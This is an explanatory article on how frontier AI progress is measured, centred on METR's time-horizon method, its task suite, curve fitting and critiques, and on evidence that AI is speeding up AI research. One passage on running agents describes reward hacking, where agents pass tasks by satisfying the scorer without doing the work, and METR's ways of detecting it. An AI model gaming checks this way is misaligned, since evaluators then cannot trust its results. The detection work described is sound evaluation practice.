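# Tracking frontier AI progress with time horizons, capability indices, effective compute and coding uplift

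## What is being measured, and why

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes the GPT series) and Google. People inside and outside these companies have long tried to estimate how fast frontier models are improving. More recently they have also asked whether AI is contributing to this progress, because the models now write much of the code and run many of the experiments used to develop their successors.

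In November 2026 an outside answer for one company came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason, as Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press. The figure is soft. It runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Nor can readers check most of the case, since Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) makes clear. ("R&D"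 is research and development.)

Decisions already depend on numbers like this one. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it; Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text and base shared safety standards on the result. Each developer would adopt limits on that scale, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. The speed of AI progress also matters outside these companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring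 AI R&D Automation*, point out that retraining workers and working out sensible rules already take years, and won't necessarily speed up when AI progress does.

### How developers make and test a model

Most frontier models are large language models, which are programs with a vast number of numerical settings that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, piece by piece. Pachocki calls this training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor, since text that a model predicts well takes less space to store. Pretraining produces a base model, whose pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

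Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's settings to favour whatever scored well. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Traditionally, more compute has meant a better model.

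An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a code editor and a command line, to work towards a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff came to work with agents. Up to 2025, staff copied short snippets from a chatbot into a text editor. Agents then began editing whole files, and by mid-2026 they were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents.

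A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench, a common one for programming, gives the model an open-source codebase and a real bug report. The model writes a fix, which has to pass the project's own tests.

### From inputs to capability and back

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. This work requires human researchers, AI labour and compute for experiments. Successful research produces better training methods, and researchers express the value of each as a compute multiplier. A method that reaches the same performance with half the compute has a multiplier of 2. Effective compute is the training compute multiplied by all such gains since some reference date. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey from 2025, gives a simple example in which a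 model is trained with twice the compute of an earlier one, using methods that need half as much compute for the same performance, and so has four times the effective compute.

More effective compute yields a more capable model. The developer puts that model to work as an agent, which adds AI labour to the next round of research, and so the chain closes into a loop:

*researchers, AI labour and experiment compute → better methods → (with training compute) more capable models → more AI labour*

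Different measures apply to different stages of AI development. At the input stage, people count compute and staff and try to establish whether humans or AI are doing the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee its actions and how the company allocates compute. Chan and colleagues also suggest measuring how researchers use their time and what share of R&D spending goes to capital. The next stage is measured by coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's coding, and researcher uplift, the same factor for everything a researcher does. Effective compute combines methods and training compute. Pretraining loss measures the base model, before reinforcement learning. Benchmarks, the indices that pool them and the time horizon (the length of task that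 an agent can complete) measure the finished model.

Some researchers directly test whether capable models can do AI research by giving agents problems from the field. METR (2026) found only a few good benchmarks of this kind. Most have no human score for comparison, or only one for 8 or 40 hours of work. An agent may also do well on textbook problems but be unable to improve a highly optimized frontier method.

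A gain at one link only partly carries over to the next. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI makes it ten times faster, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Even if coding were instant, the speedup would only be 2 times. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once agents produced much more code.

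Cotra estimates how much research labour must have sped up if overall progress has doubled. If training compute is growing no faster than before, better methods must account for all of the acceleration, so compute multipliers must be arriving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. New methods need experiments as well as people. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, which Cotra, rounding for uncertainty, puts at roughly four- to ninefold. The equal weighting is a guess, and the answer is sensitive to it. Still, researchers at a laboratory may well be working several times faster while its overall progress has only doubled.

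### Slope and doubling time

Several of the quantities in this field grow exponentially, which means that they multiply by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up is a multiplication, such growth makes a straight line, and the slope of the line is the growth rate. The doubling time expresses the same thing in months. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year:

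- doubling every 7 months gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3-fold a year;
- doubling every 4 months gives 2^3, or 8-fold a year.

Anthropic puts the doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete at about four months, down from seven. Over two years, task length would grow by a factor of about 64 at the faster rate, compared with 11 at the slower one. On a logarithmic chart, the faster line is only 1.75 times as steep, so headlines can describe the same change very differently.

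Progress on other measures is reported as a yearly change rather than a doubling time, such as the points a capability index gains or the amount pretraining loss falls. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures. They found that log-perplexity, a form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, a slope 7.1 times as steep.

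It does not follow that OpenAI's models are getting better seven times as fast. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling an improvement large or small requires a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. The objection seems right, and it applies most strongly to comparisons between measures. It applies less to the finding that one measure's trend changed at a certain date, although even there a change in what a unit means can be mistaken for a change in the models.

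### Three ways to go faster

An index that has been rising by 10 points a year might depart from that trend in several ways. It might jump 10 points once and then continue at its old pace. It might start rising by a steady 20 points a year. Or its yearly gains might keep growing, from 20 points in the first year to 40 in the next and 80 in the one after.

| Points gained since the change | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
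|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| One-off jump | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Steeper, steady slope | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Slope that keeps steepening | 20 | 60 | 140 |

In all three cases, the index is at 20 at the end of the first year. Scores from within the year would help to tell the cases apart, but developers release a limited number of models and every score has some noise. The difference matters for planning because after the jump the index stays one year ahead of its old course permanently, while on the steady slope its lead grows by another year every year.

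In the extreme case of a steepening slope, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 7 months, the next takes 3.5, then 1.75, and infinitely many doublings would fit within 14 months. This curve is a hyperbola. A real quantity might follow it for a while, but could not become infinite.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, fitted several curves, including a hyperbola, to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times faster than that of other models, so real data can combine these shapes.

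The choice of models can determine whether a chart shows a single jump or a steeper slope. If the chart includes only public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls that reading valid until one adds Anthropic's unreleased models, which point to a steeper slope.

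### When the product does the research

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence.

The term "recursive self-improvement" is used loosely. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in mid-2026 that AI had not reached that point. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used it for "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to any contribution by AI to speeding up AI research. Recursive self-improvement has already started under the Axios definition but not under Anthropic's, so a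 claim that it "has started" is unclear unless the speaker specifies a definition.

The claim that AI speeds up research is different from the claim that the speed-up feeds on itself. A tool that doubled the pace of research and never improved would give the chart a steeper but steady slope. In a speed-up that feeds on itself, each better model helps more than the last one did, so the next model arrives sooner or is better still, and the help grows again. If nothing else slowed it, that process would keep making the slope steeper.

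The shape of a capability curve does not settle whether AI is speeding up AI research, because other factors also affect the curve. Cotra notes that each new compute multiplier takes more work to find than the last. AI's help would then have to keep growing just to hold progress at a doubled pace, so a straight line could hide a working research feedback loop. A curve could also bend upwards without AI doing any research, because revenue growth creates another feedback loop by paying for more compute. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. Whether the research loop is strong enough to sustain itself depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

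### Why one benchmark cannot carry a long trend

Distinguishing a sudden jump in AI progress from a steady trend, or a steady trend from one that is speeding up or slowing down, takes years of measurements on a single scale. Ordinary benchmarks do not stay useful that long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge published in 2020. Random guessing scores 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 43.9%; GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, followed by GPT-4o at 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 at 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. Once every frontier model scored between 88% and 93%, the test was saturated. The differences between models could have been due to chance, and companies stopped reporting the results.

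MMLU scores rose quickly until 2023 and then nearly levelled off because of the test's limits, not because AI progress had nearly stopped. Scores bunch at the bottom when almost every question is too hard for the models and at the top when they answer almost every question correctly. We can learn much about a model from a gain in points only between these extremes.

Scores on newer tests have also risen, in some cases faster. On SWE-bench, models went from low single digits to saturation in two years. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, they went from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU, rose from 13.4% when the test opened in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

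Replacing a benchmark that has become too easy with a harder one makes it possible to distinguish the newest models, but the new scores do not continue the old trend. Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder than MMLU, but, as Lee points out, nobody can say by how much, so 44.7% on Humanity's Last Exam cannot be plotted on the same line as 90.2% on MMLU. Epoch AI statistically combines many overlapping benchmarks into one index. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) replaces percentages with the time people need for the tasks a model can do. Both approaches still need harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

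## How a time horizon is measured

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability in human working time. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. METR has since changed part of the task suite and corrected the curve fitting, so a model's published horizon can change even if the model hasn't.

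### The tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research engineering problems in machine learning, each meant to take eight hours. These include writing a fast routine for a graphics chip and getting an old model, GPT-3.5, to solve as many programming-contest problems as possible. METR wrote the other 66 tasks, called "software atomic actions", which are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds.

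| Time a person needs | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for 30 times faster |

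METR included the very short tasks so that it could measure old models. GPT-3 failed every HCAST and RE-Bench task, and nobody can estimate a horizon for a model that fails everything. But GPT-2 got about 40% of the short tasks right and GPT-3 about 65%, so METR could start its trend in 2019 instead of 2023.

A program scores every attempt, and the instructions contain nearly everything a competent outsider needs to do the task. METR can therefore run thousands of attempts cheaply, but the suite leaves out work that only a person can judge.

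Some tasks are near-copies of others, such as crosswords of different sizes, and a model that solves one usually solves the rest. METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task in a family of *n* by 1/√*n*, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

### Timing the people

METR measures how long tasks take by paying professionals to do them. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks in a purpose-built web app, because the ordinary set-up adds several seconds, which is longer than a two-second task itself.

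The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took when they completed it successfully. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so 30 minutes and two hours give 60 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 75. The geometric mean suits quantities that vary by ratios, as these times roughly do. It also predicted the models' success better than the ordinary average did.

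METR leaves out people's failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues argue that a large share of the failures are weak evidence of difficulty, since some people lacked the expertise and others gave up early, which the pay scheme encouraged. But the people who finish a hard task are probably the fast ones, so leaving out the failures makes long tasks look shorter than they are and models look weaker. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (November 2026), counted the failed attempts as well and got horizons 28–47% longer.

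In RE-Bench, human participants had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR sets each task's length at eight hours. To succeed, an agent must match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

METR had no usable human time for 21 tasks in the original suite, so its researchers estimated how long those tasks would take. METR (2026) later checked such estimates on tasks that people had also completed, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Times from a single person are not very precise either, with 80% within a factor of about three of the true length.

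### Running the agents

METR gives the model a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and read the results, and adjusts the scaffold on a separate set of practice tasks. Each agent attempted each task about eight times in the original study, but METR now uses six independent runs, according to its estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A run continues until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. If the scoring program gives a mark on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at human performance.

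Agents sometimes pass a task by satisfying the scoring program without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. METR looks for it with keyword searches, language models that read the transcripts, and manual checks. Several human reviewers then examine the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score. They also check whether the agent ran out of budget. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not test every model. In mid-2026, for example, it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so gaps in the chart are not evidence of a slowdown.

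### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR now has, for each model, a success rate on every task and a length for every task. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is how long the task takes people, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. If *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the formula gives one half, which is why *h* is called the 50% horizon.

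The fit resembles item response theory, the statistical method behind many school and university tests. With this method, examiners estimate a question's difficulty from how candidates did on it. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, so it can calculate each model's horizon without data from other models.

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate *p*:

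*h*(*p*) = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose that a model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. The slope is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Even odds have a log-odds of 0. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Each halving of the task adds 0.6, so it takes 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3, halvings to get from 50% to 80%. Halving 120 minutes 2.3 times leaves about 24 minutes. (To use the formula directly with natural logarithms, divide 0.6 by the logarithm of 2, which gives a β of 0.87 and the same answer.)

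| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The fivefold gap between the two horizons is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, and that both doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 and 207 days. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could determine the result.

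The curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, though the assumption held well outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The way people spend their time may be part of the reason. METR's researchers watched 50 recordings and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

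A logistic curve also fits careless mistakes poorly. It predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so the fit can only account for a strong model's occasional failure on one by making the whole curve shallower. METR demonstrated this on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better results. METR also found that it had mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes in the fit until March 2026. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

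### The intervals

METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, to see how much the result would change with a different draw of tasks. It draws a new sample of task families from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It then fits the curve again and records the horizon. METR did this 10,000 times for the trend in the paper, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. For single models, the interval often extends a factor of two in either direction.

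Much of this error is common to all models. If the two-hour tasks in the suite are unusually easy for AI, every model's measured horizon will be too long. On a logarithmic chart, that moves the whole line up but hardly changes its slope, so the doubling time is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler confirmed this by including the uncertainty in the human times in the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

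Forecasts are less sensitive to errors in the current time horizon than to errors in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one month of work, about 167 hours, would take eight more doublings, or 4.8 years if each takes 218 days. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that would add one doubling, or 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

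### What the number does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a human would take, not how long the agent works. METR says agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they write in one go what a person would build up in steps. Repeating a task does not make it longer. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the previous ones.

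The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for the model. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 fails a two-hour task, trying again may therefore be of little use.

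A time horizon is also a poor guide to what share of jobs AI can do. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Even within software, the comparison is with a person new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. On a few real issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

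A model with a two-hour horizon is not equivalent to a person with two hours. Kwa and colleagues fitted the same curve to the contractors, who could spend up to eight hours on a task, and got a human horizon of about an hour and a half. They consider this artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded quitting, but it shows how much the measured horizon depends on the test conditions.

### The seven-month trend

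The horizon of frontier models grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the 12 points. The slope of the line corresponds to a doubling time of 207 days, or about 7 months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

A straight line, in which the horizon gains the same number of minutes every year, fitted the data badly, because the horizon grew by only about five minutes between 2019 and GPT-4's release in March 2023, then by more than an hour and a half in the next two years. A hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date, also fitted poorly. The exponential curve explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

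With 12 models and a two-parameter curve that already fits so well, extra parameters would mostly have fitted noise, even if a more flexible curve could have matched the points more closely. One such curve is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows. The early part of a curve that levels off, such as a logistic curve, looks just like an exponential, so until growth slows, the data contain almost no information about where the ceiling is.

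This makes the exponential only a good summary of the years from 2019 to early 2025. The paper gives a reason to expect a different trend in the long run. An AI that could do everything human experts can do, with a success rate of at least 50%, would have an infinite 50% horizon, because no task would be too long for it. For anyone to build such a system, horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point.

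There were early signs of a faster trend. The o3 model was further above the trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and fitting only the models from 2024 and 2025 gave a shorter doubling time, though there were only seven frontier models in that period. The paper suggested that the trend might be faster because developers had begun training models to act as agents, and that this could be a one-time boost.

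METR also ran the method on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the programming benchmark SWE-bench, and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on its own tasks over the same period. Part of this difference comes from how task times were determined. SWE-bench Verified uses annotators' estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. When METR timed its contractors on four of the "under 15 minutes" problems, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the times for easy tasks lowers the measured time horizons of weaker models, which steepens the trend line and shortens the doubling time.

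### The January 2026 revision

By the end of 2025, few of the tasks in the suite were still beyond the best models. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, which made little difference to the results.

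When METR retested 14 models, the early ones had shorter time horizons than before and the later ones had longer ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. These changes made the trend since 2023 steeper, even though the models were the same. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the trend line from 2019 combines their old results with the new results for later models.

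| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| 2023 to 2025 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 to 2025 | 109 days | 89 days |

Brackets show 95% intervals where METR gave them. The original suite's figure of 196 days differs slightly from the paper's 207 because METR had added models from late 2025.

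People cite all of these doubling times, often without their dates, though they imply very different growth rates. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 197 days, about 7-fold if every 131 days, and about 17-fold if every 89 days. Press accounts of the chart also confuse the figures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on the original plot as four months, but it was seven. METR later found a doubling time of roughly four months for models released since 2023.

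With either suite, a later starting date gives a shorter doubling time, so the acceleration does not depend on the change of tasks. Its size depends on both the suite and the starting date. Some of the speed after 2023 may also reflect Fithian's flat stretch, the range where progress comes easily. Frontier models' time horizons rose through that range, from about 3 minutes to about 30, between GPT-4 in March 2023 and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. The flat stretch cannot explain the growth since then, which took place on harder tasks.

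### Measurements in 2026

The following are METR's estimates for some of the leading models. The estimates for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 date from January 2026, before METR corrected the fit, and would now be somewhat different.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
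| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

METR (2026) reported in February that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 failed so few tasks that the upper limit for its time horizon was more than five times the estimate. When METR added the early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

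The pace surprised people who follow these numbers professionally. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews a January forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. The 2019 to 2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Within two months, the record had risen from about 5 hours to about 12. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because its uncertainty interval was wide, but concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

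METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, in an update by Kinniment and colleagues. The update used far longer tasks than before, as well as more open-ended work, on which models did worse. Citing the technology news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that on the tasks with checkable answers, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now complete work that takes a person about a week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

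That is about 110 days, which is between the since-2023 and since-2024 figures of Time Horizon 1.1. A rough calculation from individual models gives a similar answer. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has doubled nearly three times since Claude Opus 4.5 came out a year earlier, or about once every four months. At the seven-month pace, it would have reached only about 17 hours. The two horizons were measured on different sets of tasks, and the change of suite in January showed how much that can affect the estimate. Still, the comparison would have to be off by more than a factor of two for the year's growth to match the old trend.

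In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that a one-month horizon would arrive in mid-2029 if the long trend continued, and most likely in 2027 if the pace of 2024 and 2025 held. Going from a one-week to a one-month horizon takes about two doublings, or a little over seven months at the latest rate. They also thought it likely that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and that this would shorten the time left to reach one month.

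## What the time-horizon trend leaves out

METR's own staff have published many of the objections to the time horizon. Some concern only how long the horizons are, not how quickly they double. Objections to the doubling time matter more for judging whether AI progress has sped up.

### The 16-hour ceiling

The Time Horizon 1.1 suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, and in May 2026 METR began warning that horizons above 16 hours measured on it are unreliable. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 failed too few tasks for this. Of 19 software tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*.

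With so few failures, a single task can change a model's estimated horizon a lot. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 8 hours or to 20. METR also recalculated every model's horizon without the 15% of tasks that are public. Most horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of its high scores on a handful of RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems. METR does not suspect cheating, because the model is good at optimization problems in general, and takes the drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can matter.

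This makes it hard to detect a change in slope. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR had put at 5.3 hours. Taken at face value, the jump to 12 hours implies a doubling time of about two months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval, also 5.3 hours, there was no progress. If it was at the top, 66 hours, the horizon was doubling every three weeks. Some errors are common to both models, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this range suggests. But it would have to be very precise to distinguish a seven-month doubling time, which predicts a 28% gain over two and a half months, from a four-month one, which predicts 54%. METR (2026) sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Lee concluded in April that nobody could say whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

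Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR doubled the number of long tasks in January, the upper limit for Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it.

### The human times

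Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's data on human completion times are too poor to support any conclusion. Witkin counts about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people from the professional networks of METR's staff. METR paid these people $50–100 an hour, so working slowly earned them more, and only the fastest person on each task received the bonus for speed. They also lacked the background an employee would have. METR's confidence intervals account for variation in which tasks and runs are sampled, but they treat the human times as exact.

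METR concedes much of this. It acknowledges that top engineers would be faster than its contractors and that other reasonable conventions could change the horizons by more than a quarter. But it defends using people without project context, because the agents have none either. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a few real issues from METR's own code, the contractors' times predicted the agents' success reasonably well, while the maintainers' much shorter times did not.

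Defenders of the chart usually argue that a constant error in the human times would shift the whole line without changing its slope. Witkin replies that the error is probably not constant. Specialists might finish the long tasks much sooner, but nobody can save much time on a two-second task, so using specialists' times would narrow the range of task lengths and lengthen the doubling time. METR answers that its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so such an error would have little effect.

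The arithmetic supports METR's view of the long trend. Time horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 14.4 doublings in seven years, or one every 5.8 months. If specialists could do the 12-hour tasks in a fifth of the time, there would still be 12.1 doublings, or one every 6.9 months.

The recent acceleration is far more sensitive to errors in estimated task length. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 3.6 to 12 hours in six months, a doubling time of about three and a half months. If METR has overstated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, the doubling time for that period becomes eight months and the acceleration disappears. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised the same worry about 2025, because nobody has checked the estimated times for most of the long tasks against a real attempt.

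It is not clear whether errors in the measured task lengths make progress look faster or slower than it is. Leaving out failed attempts shortens the measured length of long tasks most, because people failed those most often, so Kwa and colleagues think they may have underestimated the pace of progress. Random noise has the opposite effect, because the tasks that look longest will include some whose times came out too high by chance. METR tried to remove this effect by adding more noise to the times, recording how the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This correction cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but barely changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so noise may have exaggerated the latest growth. METR warns against relying on the exact figure. In the simulations, a realistic amount of extra noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged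 and sometimes more than doubled it.

In March 2026, METR corrected a regularization error that had penalized steep success curves. The error tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which also made the trend too steep. The correction was small compared with the width of recent models' intervals.

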